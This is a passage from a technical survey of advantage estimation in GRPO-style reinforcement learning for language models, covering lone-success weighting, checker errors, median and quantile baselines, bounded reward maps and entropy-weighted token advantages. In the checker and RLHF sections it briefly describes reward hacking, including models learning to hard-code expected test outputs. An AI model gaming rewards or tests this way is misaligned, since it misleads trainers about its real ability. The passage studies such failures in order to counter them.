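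All-correct groups need less effort than all-wrong ones. Skipping their prompts and returning to them occasionally frees the sampling budget for harder prompts. If the responses already exist, giving them a small positive advantage takes little extra compute. In experiments by He and colleagues, treating only all-correct groups raised MATH500 accuracy from 58.6% to 60.8%, while treating only all-wrong groups raised it to 63.2%. In a smaller experiment by Le and colleagues, all-correct groups helped more, with a gain of 1.0 point compared with 0.5 from all-wrong groups.

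## When one score in a group is extreme

GRPO can learn from a group that contains both right and wrong responses, but a single unusual score can determine most of the update. With right-or-wrong rewards, the unusual score is the only pass or the only failure in the group. With graded rewards, it can be far outside the range of the other scores.

### The weight of a lone success

Suppose a fraction $p$ of the responses in a group score 1 and the rest score 0. The mean reward is $p$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so GRPO's formula gives correct and wrong responses the advantages

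$$A_+ = \frac{1-p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}, \qquad A_- = \frac{-p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = -\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}$$

When one of 16 responses is correct, it gets +3.87 and each incorrect response gets −0.26. When 15 of the 16 are correct, the one incorrect response gets −3.87. In an evenly split group, each correct response gets +1 and each incorrect response gets −1.

The advantage of a lone success is $\sqrt{G-1}$, so it grows with the group size $G$ and reaches 7.94 with 64 responses. The group's update is not unusually large, because it is proportional to the standard deviation of the scores, according to the formula from Bay and Yearick in the previous section. The standard deviation is 0.24 for one success in 16 and 0.5 for an even split. But one response carries half of the total weight in that smaller update.

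### A discovery or a checker error

If the checker wrongly accepts one answer in a group of 16 wrong ones, that answer gets an advantage of +3.87, the same as a single correct answer would get. Without the error, the group would have had no effect. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on checker errors, notes that an idealised proof that GRPO raises the success rate holds for any right-or-wrong reward. GRPO therefore reinforces whatever the checker accepts, including wrong answers.

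False passes do the most damage on hard prompts. Suppose the checker accepts 1% of wrong answers. If the model solves a prompt 5% of the time, 84% of passes are genuine. At a success rate of 1%, only half are genuine, and at 0.1%, only 9%. A lone pass is also most common on hard prompts.

The cause of the error matters too. If a checker accepts wrong answers at random, the updates reinforce a different mistake each time and partly cancel. If it always accepts a certain kind of wrong answer, such as a program that hard-codes the expected outputs of the visible tests, the updates reinforce that kind of answer and the model learns to produce it.

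The group's scores alone cannot show whether an extreme score reflects a discovery or a scoring error, so other evidence is needed. Scoring the same response again exposes random errors, but a systematic error will recur, and catching it takes a different kind of check, such as hidden tests or a review of the reasoning. To limit the extra work, a trainer can recheck only responses that are the sole pass in their group. If the response fails the second check, setting its reward to 0 gives the whole group the same reward, so the error has no effect.

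How much to trust a verdict also depends on the type of checker. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) studies checks that look for errors, such as a small set of tests for a program. A program that fails such a test is wrong, but one that passes may still have errors the tests missed. So a lone failure in an easy group is much more trustworthy than a lone pass in a hard one, although GRPO gives both the same weight. This difference is less reliable when a language model looks for the errors, because it can also reject valid solutions.

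### The case for dropping the standard deviation

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) proposes removing two divisions from GRPO: the one by the length of each response and the one by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The resulting method is called Dr. GRPO, for "GRPO Done Right", and its advantage is simply

$$A_i = R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)$$

One success in 16 now gets +0.94 and each failure −0.06, while an even split gives +0.5 and −0.5.

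Dividing by the standard deviation gives some prompts more weight than others, because the standard deviation differs from prompt to prompt. Bay and Yearick show that, for large groups, Dr. GRPO increases the average success rate $p$, while GRPO increases the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$. The slope of that function is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is 4.6 at a success rate of 5% and 2 at 50%. GRPO therefore gives a small improvement 2.3 times as much weight at 5% as at 50%. A prompt the model already solves 95% of the time gets the same extra weight, which is harder to justify.

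Dropping the standard deviation reduces the influence of a group with a lone success relative to the rest of the batch, but it doesn't change the balance within the group. The success still has 15 times the weight of each failure, so a false pass dominates the group.

The factor $1/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of a group's rewards, can vary more in larger groups. It ranges from 2.0 to 3.0 in mixed groups of 8 but can reach 8.1 in groups of 64. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) measured it in five GRPO runs with groups of 8 and found averages of 2.84 on the hardest prompts and 2.43 on easy ones, a difference of 17%. Bay and Yearick calculate that, with very large groups on the Big-Math problems, prompts with success rates below 10% or above 90% get 13.9% of the gradient without division by $\sigma$ and 24.7% with it. In a simulation with groups of 8, these prompts'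 share rose only from 14.3% to 17.0%.

The extra weight can also help with hard prompts. The same simulation trained 6,000 artificial prompts, each with its own single parameter, for 150 steps. The hardest quarter reached an average success rate of 0.99 with GRPO and 0.88 with Dr. GRPO. Some of this gap may come from step size, because Dr. GRPO's updates are at most half as large at the same learning rate. The simulated checker made no mistakes, so extra weight on rare successes carried no risk.

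Training experiments with language models show small effects:

- *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* compared the two methods on Qwen2.5-1.5B and found that Dr. GRPO made wrong answers much shorter while preserving accuracy. This benefit probably comes from removing the division by length.
- *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) trained a model with about 1 billion parameters on GSM8K for 80 steps. Dr. GRPO reached 52.9% and 54.4% with two random seeds, compared with 52.6% for GRPO, and the gap was no larger than the difference between seeds.
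- *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) changed only the division by the standard deviation. Removing it raised a score for how faithfully Llama-3.1-8B expresses uncertainty by 0.06 on average, where earlier methods score about 0.67.

### One extreme graded score

Scores from a reward model or a rubric can be far apart, unlike right-or-wrong rewards. If five responses have rewards 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.2, so GRPO's advantages are −1.5, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1.5. If the middle reward is 10 instead of 0.5, the mean rises to 2.4 and the standard deviation to 3.8.

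| Reward | 0.2 | 0.4 | 10 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | −0.58 | −0.53 | +2.00 | −0.47 | −0.42 |
| Dr. GRPO | −2.2 | −2.0 | +7.6 | −1.8 | −1.6 |
| Median and MAD | −2 | −1 | +47 | 0 | +1 |

Under GRPO, the advantage of the extreme response can never exceed $\sqrt{G-1}$, which is 2 in a group of five, but its reward distorts the advantages of the other four responses. Those with rewards of 0.6 and 0.8, which GRPO previously reinforced, now have negative advantages. The gap in advantage between the best and worst of the four has shrunk from 3.0 to 0.16, so the model learns almost nothing about which of them is better.

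Dr. GRPO keeps the original gaps between the other four rewards, but their advantages are all still negative, and it does not limit the advantage of the extreme reward. If the extreme reward were 1,000, its advantage would be about 800.

A common statistical remedy is to replace the mean with the median and the standard deviation with the median absolute deviation (MAD). The median reward is 0.6, and the distances from it are 0.4, 0.2, 9.4, 0 and 0.2. Their median is 0.2, so the advantages are −2, −1, +47, 0 and +1. This restores the gap of 3.0 between the best and worst ordinary responses and gives the response with 0.8 a positive advantage again. But the extreme response now has 47 times the weight of the next-best one.

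Whether to limit that weight depends on whether the score of 10 is correct. If it is, the response with 0.8 is far below what the model can do, and a negative advantage is reasonable. If the scorer made a mistake, GRPO reinforces the wrongly scored response and discards the useful comparison among the other four responses.

### MC-GRPO: a median for small groups

Kim (2026), in *MC-GRPO*, uses the median for a slightly different problem. In groups of two or four responses, the mean is a noisy estimate of how well the model usually does, so a response can end up with a negative advantage when it deserves a positive one. MC-GRPO samples one more response than usual, which makes the group's size odd, and computes

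$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{median}(R)}{\text{MAD}(R) + \varepsilon}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The median response has an advantage of zero, so the method leaves it out of the update, and the number of responses used for training stays at $G$.

To measure sign errors, Kim sampled 128 responses to each of 250 prompts and treated the signs from the full set as correct. He then drew 20 random subsets of 2, 4 and 8 responses per prompt and counted how often a response's sign differed. Errors were most common with 2 and 4 responses, and the median produced fewer errors than the mean in all three combinations of model and dataset.

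In a second experiment, Kim tested whether wrong signs hurt training by reversing the signs of randomly chosen advantages while training Qwen3-1.7B on GSM8K with groups of 8. Accuracy fell steadily as the share of reversed signs rose, and reversing 5% lowered it by about 4 points. These results probably overstate the harm from a noisy mean. In groups of four or eight, a noisy mean usually reverses the signs of small advantages, from responses near the average, while random reversal also affects the largest ones.

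The main results on GSM8K with the same model were:

| Responses used per prompt | GRPO | GRPO with one extra response | MC-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.9% | 79.7% | 83.5% |
| 4 | 81.3% | 80.4% | 84.0% |
| 8 | 84.5% | 83.3% | 84.6% |

The middle column is a control that samples an extra response but keeps the mean, then drops the response with the smallest advantage. The extra response explains little of the gain at $G=2$. However, Kim's tables are inconsistent about whether MC-GRPO sampled three or four responses in that run, so the control may have had one fewer response than MC-GRPO. MC-GRPO with two responses was more accurate than GRPO with four, and took 1,521 seconds to train instead of 2,383.

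Gains also appeared with four other models. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, training with two responses raised accuracy on MATH500 from 72.2% to 76.8%. In the same setting, training on the same kind of problems raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 16.7% to 23.3%, a difference of two problems. Kim labels the results for a combined accuracy and formatting reward as placeholders, so they are not evidence.

### Why the median works differently for right-or-wrong rewards

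When only two rewards are possible, the mean of a mixed group lies between them, so every correct response gets a positive advantage and every wrong one a negative advantage. The sign reversal that MC-GRPO is meant to fix therefore cannot occur. It can occur on GSM8K, where Kim gave 2 points for an exact match and 1.5 for the right number in another format. On MATH500, the accuracy reward was either 0 or 2, so any reversals must come from the separate formatting reward or from unanimous subsets, whose advantages are zero.

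The MAD also fails in an odd-sized group with two possible rewards, because it is always zero. More than half of the responses share the same reward, so that reward is the median and more than half of the distances from it are zero. With rewards of 0, 0 and 2, the successful response gets an advantage of $2/\varepsilon$, which would be 20,000 if $\varepsilon$ were 0.0001. Kim doesn't specify $\varepsilon$ or say how the training code handles this case.

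The results for Dr. GRPO are easier to interpret because Kim's version subtracts the median without dividing by anything, so a zero MAD does no harm. With Qwen3-1.7B at $G=2$, it raised GSM8K accuracy from 79.2% to 85.4%, and with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct it raised MATH500 accuracy from 73.0% to 76.2%. These gains were about as large as those with the MAD, which suggests that subtracting the median matters more than rescaling. When rewards are right-or-wrong, the full formula should use a fixed scale in place of a zero MAD.

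### Quantile baselines

For right-or-wrong rewards, subtracting the median means that only the minority result affects training. If most responses fail, the failures get zero and the successes a positive advantage. If most succeed, the successes get zero and the failures a negative one. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantile Advantage Estimation*, make the switching point adjustable. Their baseline is the $K$-quantile of the group's rewards, the smallest reward that at least a fraction $K$ of the responses do not exceed:

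$$A_i = \frac{R_i - b_K}{\text{std}(R) + \varepsilon}, \qquad b_K = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } p \le 1-K \\ 1 & \text{if } p > 1-K \end{cases}$$

With the usual setting of $K=0.4$, the switch happens at a success rate of 60%. If one response in 16 succeeds, it gets an advantage of +4.13, slightly more than in GRPO, and the 15 failures get zero. If one in 16 fails, it gets −4.13 and the successes get zero. In training, about 80% of responses had zero advantage.

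The aim is to control the model's entropy. Wu and colleagues observed that DAPO's looser clipping kept entropy from collapsing but then let it rise too far, mostly because of responses with negative advantages. Removing the penalties on hard prompts, where many responses fail, should limit the rise.

Their mathematical explanation of the change in entropy assumes that the update to a response's raw score is proportional to $\pi(y)A(y)$, where $\pi(y)$ is the probability of response $y$ and $A(y)$ is its advantage. But the exact average update is proportional to $\pi(y)(A(y)-\bar{A})$, where $\bar{A}$ is the average advantage. Subtracting $\bar{A}$ cancels any fixed baseline, so to a first approximation, changing the baseline has no average effect on entropy. The effect in practice presumably comes from sampling noise, clipping and repeated updates on the same batch.

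The experiments do show an effect. The table gives average accuracy over 32 attempts per problem, before and after the switch to a quantile baseline:

| Model and method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base, DAPO | 39.7 → 48.2 | 32.7 → 34.9 | 92.1 → 93.0 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, Clip-Cov | 42.4 → 46.0 | 33.0 → 37.4 | 87.4 → 90.2 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, KL-Cov | 44.9 → 44.7 | 33.3 → 33.4 | 86.0 → 88.0 |
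| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, GSPO | 43.8 → 47.5 | 31.2 → 32.5 | 90.0 → 89.4 |

Clip-Cov and KL-Cov already restrain tokens that reduce entropy, and GSPO clips whole responses instead of individual tokens. Ten of the twelve results improved, but the largest gain was on a benchmark of 30 problems. Changing DAPO's upper clipping limit achieved much less, and its best score on AIME 2024 was 40.6%.

Wu and colleagues also tested each half of the method separately. With DAPO's usual upper limit of 1.28, dropping the failures on hard prompts gave nearly the full benefit. With a limit of 1.2, dropping the successes on easy prompts mattered more. They recommend $K=0.4$ when entropy is high and $K=0.6$ when it is low.

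Neither a median nor a quantile protects against a false pass. On a hard prompt, both remove the failures from the update and leave only the response that passed, so if the checker passed it by mistake, the whole update reinforces a wrong response.

### RoVR-GSPO: limiting the extreme score

Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) prove in *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* that, for graded scores, the problems in the five-response example are general. Their first proposition is that, under GRPO's own formula, as one reward grows without limit, its advantage approaches $\sqrt{G-1}$ and every other advantage approaches $-1/\sqrt{G-1}$, so the differences among the others vanish.

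Their second proposition shows why a better baseline is not enough. Suppose the baseline barely moves when one reward becomes extreme, as with a median, and a method divides every reward's distance from the baseline by the same scale. If the scale stays small, the extreme response's advantage grows without limit, like the +47 above. If the scale grows enough to limit that advantage, all the other responses' advantages shrink to zero. A method has to compress the distances themselves to avoid both outcomes.

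Their method, RoVR-GSPO, does this with a bounded map:

$$\chi_\kappa(u) = \frac{u}{\sqrt{1+(u/\kappa)^2}}, \qquad A_i = \frac{\chi_\kappa(R_i-\hat\theta)}{\sqrt{s_{\min}^2 + \frac{1}{G}\sum_j \chi_\kappa(R_j-\hat\theta)^2}}$$

Here $\hat\theta$ is a robust baseline and $s_{\min}$ is a small constant. The map leaves small distances almost unchanged and keeps its output between $-\kappa$ and $\kappa$. To find the baseline, the method splits the rewards into blocks and computes a centre for each block, giving distant values little influence. It then combines the centres, using a correction that makes the result less noisy than their median.

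Using the median as a simpler baseline, the five-response example becomes:

| Reward | 0.2 | 0.4 | 10 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded map, $\kappa=1$ | −0.76 | −0.40 | +2.03 | 0 | +0.40 |
| Bounded map, $\kappa=0.2$ | −1.20 | −0.94 | +1.34 | 0 | +0.94 |

At $\kappa=1$, the extreme response has about the same advantage as in GRPO, but the gap among the other responses is 1.16 instead of 0.16. Reducing $\kappa$ to 0.2 widens that gap to 2.14 and lowers the extreme response's advantage to 1.34. However, a genuine score of 10 then receives little more advantage than a score of 0.8, so choosing $\kappa$ requires deciding in advance how large a score difference to trust.

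Li and colleagues tested the formula on 5,000 stored groups of 16 responses that a reward model had scored. They changed one score in each group by 16 times the standard deviation of all the scores and measured how much of the original contrast among the other 15 remained:

| Method | Contrast kept | Growth in scale |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO's formula | 3.6% | 27.4× |
| Robust baseline only | 3.5% | 28.2× |
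| Robust baseline and bounded map | 52.0% | 1.9× |

The robust baseline moved by only 0.06 standard deviations, compared with 1.0 for the mean, but it preserved no more contrast than GRPO, as the second proposition predicts. However, the changes were very large because scores varied much less within a group than across the whole dataset. Even a change of 4 overall standard deviations was 28 times the typical spread within a group. With a change of that size, GRPO kept 14.5% of the contrast and the bounded map kept 52.9%.

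The other half of RoVR-GSPO deals with extreme importance ratios. GSPO weights each response by the geometric mean of its token ratios, which is computed from the average of their logarithms. RoVR-GSPO replaces that average with a robust one. In tests on stored responses, this reduced the effect of one extreme token on the response's weight by 26%, and the effect of disturbing 20% of the tokens by 87%. In the 20% case, how often a response crossed the clipping limit changed little.

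Each training result was the average of three runs. Across five mathematics benchmarks, RoVR-GSPO beat GSPO by 2.1 points with Qwen3-4B-Base and 1.3 points with OLMo-3-7B-Instruct when a program checked the answers. With scores from a reward model, the gains were 4.0 and 2.0 points. The larger gains with a reward model fit the theory, since a reward model's scores can be extreme. But in the Qwen experiment, the reward half alone added 1.0 point, while the ratio half alone added 2.2. Two thirds of that 1.0 point came from AIME 2025, where the difference was one problem out of 30. The tests on stored scores are therefore stronger evidence for the bounded map than the training results.

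The bounded map doesn't help with right-or-wrong rewards either. Suppose one response in a group of 16 passes and the baseline is the median. The 15 failures then have a distance of zero, and the pass has a distance of 1. Dividing by the scale gives the pass an advantage of about $\sqrt{16}=4$ for any $\kappa$, slightly more than GRPO gives it.

### Bounding the scores of a reward model

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model trained on people's choices between responses provides the scores. Extreme scores are especially suspect there, because training pushes the policy towards responses that the reward model overrates, a problem known as reward hacking. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, bound the score before the training algorithm uses it:

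$$r_{\text{RL}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r-r_{\text{ref}})}}$$

Here $r$ is the response's score and $r_{\text{ref}}$ is the score of a reference response, written by the model as it was before reinforcement learning. The result is the reward model's estimate of the probability that a person would prefer the response to the reference, so Fu and colleagues call the method Preference as Reward (PAR). If the reference scores 1, responses scoring 2, 4 and 10 get rewards of 0.73, 0.95 and 0.9999. Raising the score from 2 to 4 adds 0.22 to the reward, while raising it from 4 to 10 adds only 0.05.

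Fu and colleagues trained Gemma2-2B with PPO on about 33,000 examples and compared ways of transforming the score. Another language model judged the results on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark against the model from before reinforcement learning, with an adjustment for length:

| Reward | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Original score | 0.1% |
| Standardised by running mean and standard deviation | 0.03% |
| Clipped to one standard deviation around the mean | 0.0% |
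| Logarithm of a centred sigmoid | 47.6% |
| Rescaled between running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| PAR | 70.8% |

Clipping failed completely even though it always limits the score. This may be because the limits follow the average, so they rise as the policy learns to obtain inflated scores. PAR instead compares every score with a fixed reference.

The win rates are near zero because training on the original score had collapsed by the end, so the comparison mostly measures which methods prevent collapse. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that PAR has little effect on the best checkpoint from a run. Its main benefit is keeping performance high for longer, which makes it easier to decide when to stop training. In further tests, PAR prevented collapse with three models but made less difference with Qwen3-4B-Base, which didn't collapse without it.

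The benefit was also smaller with GRPO, possibly because extreme rewards mainly disrupt PPO's value function, which GRPO doesn't have. GRPO already limits each advantage to $\sqrt{G-1}$. Bounding the scores first can still preserve some contrast among the ordinary responses. With a reference score of 0.5, applying PAR and then GRPO to the five-response example gives −0.85, −0.61, +1.94, −0.36 and −0.12. The gap between the highest and lowest advantages of the ordinary responses grows from 0.16 to 0.72, but all four remain negative because GRPO still subtracts the mean.

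Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, hedge against errors in the scores instead of bounding them. They suppose that the scores for a prompt could be wrong by a total of $\delta$, and seek the policy that would lose least compared with the best policy under the corrected scores. In the worst case, the whole error falls on the response with the largest value of

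$$\hat{r}_i - \delta\pi_i$$

where $\hat{r}_i$ is its score and $\pi_i$ its current probability. The method gives a bonus to responses for which this value is high. Suppose two responses have scores of 1.0 and 0.8, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and $\delta=0.5$. Their values are 0.55 and 0.75, so the bonus favours the second response. The policy therefore spreads its probability over several good responses instead of relying entirely on the one with the highest score.

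This approach at first gives more weight to a rare response with an extreme score, which is the opposite of what PAR does. It later stops the policy from concentrating on that response, which limits the damage if the score is wrong. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the best score on a held-out measure of quality was 1.43, compared with 1.27 for GRPO and 1.20 for PPO. A more pessimistic method, which maximises the reward in the worst case, scored only 0.79.

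## Keeping the sign of the outcome and weighting uncertain tokens

Several methods keep the sign of GRPO's advantage but use token entropy to adjust its size for each token. In correct responses, they generally reinforce uncertain tokens at least as much as confident ones. In wrong responses, some methods penalise uncertain tokens less than confident ones, while others penalise them more.

We can compare the formulas using the earlier group of eight responses, two of them correct, in which GRPO gives +1.73 to correct responses and −0.58 to wrong ones. We apply them to an uncertain token with entropy 1.28 and a nearly certain one with entropy 0.11. We assume that entropy across the group's tokens has a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.5.

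### The 80/20 mask

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, train only on the most uncertain tokens:

$$A_{i,t} = \begin{cases} A_i & \text{if } H_{i,t} \ge \tau \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The threshold $\tau$ selects the most uncertain 20% of tokens in each batch. In a sample of over a million tokens that Qwen3-8B wrote for AIME problems, the threshold was 0.672. At this value, the uncertain token keeps its full advantage of +1.73 or −0.58, and the nearly certain one gets zero.

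Masking 80% of the tokens removes less than 80% of the update. More than half of the sampled tokens had an entropy below 0.01, and the policy gradient barely changes the probabilities of tokens the model is that sure of.

Wang and colleagues compared the mask with ordinary DAPO on six mathematics benchmarks:

| Model | All tokens | Top 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 53.7% | 54.2% |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | 61.4% | 64.4% |
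| Qwen3-32B-Base | 66.6% | 70.7% |

The gain grew with model size, and responses became 24% to 61% longer. With the 8-billion-parameter model, keeping 10% or 50% of tokens made little difference, but training only on the least uncertain 80% did much worse.

These experiments did not include a random 20% of tokens as a control. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested one with Qwen3-8B-Base. Training on a random fifth of tokens averaged 33.7% over four benchmarks, compared with 34.4% for training on all tokens. Training on the most uncertain fifth also averaged 34.4%, but scored only 1.8% on AIME, compared with 5.8% for all tokens. The update from a random subset points, on average, in the same direction as the full update, so it is unsurprising that a fifth of the tokens is enough. At this model size, the mask's success is therefore weak evidence that entropy identifies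 the tokens that matter. The gains at 14 and 32 billion parameters are harder to explain this way, but nobody has reported a random control for them.

### The capped entropy bonus

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning with Exploration*, keep every token and add a bonus that grows with entropy:

$$A_{i,t} = A_i + \min\left(\alpha H_{i,t},\ \frac{|A_i|}{\kappa}\right)$$

The GRPO experiments use $\alpha=0.4$ and $\kappa=2$. The cap limits the bonus to half the size of the advantage, so the bonus can never reverse the advantage's sign. The training code treats the entropy as a constant, so the bonus does not directly reward the model for being uncertain.

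For the uncertain token, $\alpha H$ is 0.51. In a correct response this is below the cap of 0.87, so the advantage becomes 1.73 + 0.51 = +2.24. In a wrong response it exceeds the cap of 0.29, so the bonus is limited to 0.29 and the penalty halves from −0.58 to −0.29. The nearly certain token gets a bonus of only 0.04 in either case.

Cheng and colleagues chose entropy because it was higher in the parts of a response that look exploratory. In responses from Qwen2.5-7B, entropy was above average for words such as "because" and "however" and for sentences where the model checked its work. After reinforcement learning, it was also higher in sentences unlike anything the original model wrote.

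Adding the bonus to GRPO raised this model's average accuracy by 0.7 to 3.2 points on four benchmarks. Pass@k improved more. On MATH500, pass@16 rose from 65.4% to 74.0%, still below the 88.8% the model scored before any reinforcement learning. The bonus therefore recovered part of the variety that GRPO had removed.

The bonus also made the model more certain. After 2,000 steps, average entropy was 0.17 with the bonus and 0.34 without it. Cheng and colleagues explain that the bonus strongly reinforces uncertain choices in correct responses, and that it shrinks as the model becomes more confident in those choices.

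### HAPO

Hindsight-Aware Policy Optimization (HAPO), from He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside*, enlarges the advantage of uncertain tokens in both directions:

$$A_{i,t} = A_i + \alpha\,\text{sign}(A_i)\,C_{i,t}, \qquad C_{i,t} = \text{clip}\left(\frac{H_{i,t}-\mu_H}{\sigma_H},\ -\frac{|A_i|}{\varphi},\ \frac{|A_i|}{\varphi}\right)$$

Here $\mu_H$ and $\sigma_H$ are the mean and standard deviation of entropy in the group. With the recommended $\alpha=0.2$ and $\varphi=2$, $C$ is at most half of $|A_i|$, so after multiplying by 0.2, the advantage changes by at most 10%.

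The uncertain token is 1.96 standard deviations above the mean, so it reaches the limit in both cases. Its advantage becomes +1.91 in a correct response and −0.64 in a wrong one. The nearly certain token is 0.38 standard deviations below the mean, and its advantage becomes +1.66 or −0.52.

In this group's wrong responses, every token more than 0.29 standard deviations from the mean reaches the limit, so HAPO mostly sets the penalty to either 90% or 110% of its original value.

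A different method is also called HAPO. *ERPO* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2027) describes it as redistributing advantages using both entropy and importance ratios, and adapting the sampling temperature and clipping range to each token's entropy. Below, HAPO means the method from He and colleagues.

### ERPO and EP-GRPO

Entropy-Regulated Policy Optimization (ERPO) combines entropy with a measure of how training has changed the model. For each sampled token, it computes the logarithm of the token's probability when sampled, minus the logarithm of its probability under the reference model from before reinforcement learning. It then standardises this difference among tokens at a similar relative position in the group's responses. Calling the result $\tilde{s}_{i,t}$, the advantage is

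$$A_{i,t} = \text{Norm}\left(A_i + \eta\,\sigma_{\text{target}}\frac{q_{i,t}}{\text{std}(q)}\right), \qquad q_{i,t} = W_{i,t}\,\text{sign}(A_i)\,\tilde{s}_{i,t}$$

$$W_{i,t} = 0.01 + 0.99\,\text{sigmoid}\left(5\,\frac{H_{i,t}-\mu_H}{\sigma_H}\right)$$

where Norm subtracts the mean over all the group's tokens and divides by their standard deviation. Yu and colleagues set $\eta=0.2$ and $\sigma_{\text{target}}=0.15$.

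The weight $W$ is 1.00 for the uncertain token and 0.14 for the nearly certain one. Suppose training has made the uncertain token more likely, with $\tilde{s}=1$, and the standard deviation of $q$ across the batch is 0.5. The correction is then 0.2 × 0.15 × 1 / 0.5 = 0.06. Before the final normalisation, the advantage is +1.79 in a correct response and −0.64 in a wrong one. If training had made the token less likely by the same amount, the values would be +1.67 and −0.52. So ERPO may penalise an uncertain token in a wrong response either more or less than GRPO does.

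These corrections are small, with a standard deviation of 0.03 across the batch. The final normalisation can have a larger effect because it counts every token equally. If the wrong responses in this group are twice as long as the correct ones, it changes the value for correct responses from +1.73 to +2.45 and the value for wrong ones from −0.58 to −0.41, even without an entropy correction.

With Qwen2.5-3B, ERPO averaged 13.7% accuracy over four benchmarks and GRPO averaged 13.0%, each across three runs. ERPO's gain over GRPO was 1.5 points with 1.5 billion parameters and 1.8 points with 7 billion, but these figures come from single runs. In one run without the entropy weight, ERPO's accuracy was 12.6%, about the same as GRPO's 12.7% with the same seed.

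Removing the outcome's sign from $q$ was far more damaging, reducing accuracy on AMC 2023, another competition benchmark, to 0%. Normally the correction vanishes when all rewards in a group are equal, because the sign of a zero advantage is zero. Without the sign, the correction remains, and the final normalisation scales it up to full size. Nearly half of the groups in the ERPO and GRPO runs had equal rewards, so the model would often have received large updates that were not based on any difference in reward.

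EP-GRPO, a related method from the same team, lets a token's sign differ from its response's. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EP-GRPO*, had a language model judge individual reasoning steps without seeing whether the final answer was correct. It judged 51.5% of the steps in wrong responses to be correct, and 6.6% of those in correct responses to be wrong. Their formula is

$$A_{i,t} = W_{i,t}A_i + 0.2\,\hat{s}_{i,t}$$

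where $W$ is nearly the same entropy weight and $\hat{s}$ is a standardised version of the change in probability, multiplied by the outcome's sign. In a wrong response, the weight reduces the nearly certain token's penalty to −0.08. If $\hat{s}=1$, the advantage becomes +0.12. The uncertain token's goes from −0.58 to −0.38, which is still a penalty, so reversals mostly affect confident tokens.

The extra term depends on how training has changed a token's probability, which is not evidence that the step is correct. In a wrong response, the term favours tokens that training has made less likely, which pulls the model back towards its starting point. In a correct response, it favours tokens that training has made more likely, which pushes the model further from that point.

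The entropy weight alone raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B from 18.1% to 19.6%, and the full method raised it to 22.9%, again in single runs. Yu and colleagues also report large gains in pass@16, but those figures follow directly from average accuracy, apparently because the calculation pooled attempts at different problems, so they are not evidence of greater variety.

### The dispute over wrong responses

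The same two tokens get quite different advantages under these formulas:

| Method | Uncertain, correct | Uncertain, wrong | Nearly certain, correct | Nearly certain, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | +1.73 | −0.58 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 80/20 mask | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0 | 0 |
| Capped bonus | +2.24 | −0.29 | +1.78 | −0.53 |
| HAPO | +1.91 | −0.64 | +1.66 | −0.52 |
| ERPO, $\tilde{s}=1$ | +1.79 | −0.64 | +1.74 | −0.59 |

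In wrong responses, the capped bonus penalises the uncertain token about half as much as the nearly certain one. RL-ZVP also penalises confident tokens most. HAPO instead penalises the uncertain token more, and the mask penalises only uncertain tokens.

The argument for penalizing uncertain tokens lightly is that they often occur where the model is choosing between approaches. A good approach can fail because of a later arithmetic error, and a heavy penalty would discourage the model from trying it again. Confident mistakes also seem to need more correction, because the model will repeat them almost every time.

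He and colleagues argue the opposite. Many confident tokens in a wrong response are notation or routine algebra that would also be right in a correct response, so penalising them adds noise. Penalising an uncertain token moves probability to alternatives that the model already rates as fairly likely. If the model chose the most likely of four tokens with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, an advantage of −0.58 lowers that token's raw score by 0.35 and raises the others by 0.17, 0.12 and 0.06. At the nearly certain position, the same advantage lowers the chosen token's raw score by only 0.01.

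The finding that about half the steps in wrong responses are correct doesn't show whether the errors occur mostly at uncertain or confident tokens.

A lighter penalty does not necessarily preserve exploration either. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) derives how updating one token changes the entropy at its position:

$$\Delta H \propto -A\left[p(\ln p + H) - \sum_v p_v^2(\ln p_v + H)\right]$$

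where $p$ is the probability of the sampled token. For the four tokens above, the bracket is +0.10 for the most likely token and −0.02, −0.11 and −0.14 for the others. Penalising the most likely token therefore raises entropy, while penalising any of the others lowers it. If every token gets the same penalty, these effects cancel on average, because the model samples the most likely token more often.

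The same kind of averaging makes the two sides look much closer than the table suggests. Let $w_+$ and $w_-$ be the advantages that a position receives in correct and wrong responses, and let $Q_v$ be the chance of a correct answer after token $v$. Ignoring clipping, length averaging and a response's effect on its own group's mean, the average update at that position is

$$(w_+ - w_-)\sum_v Q_v\nabla\pi_v$$

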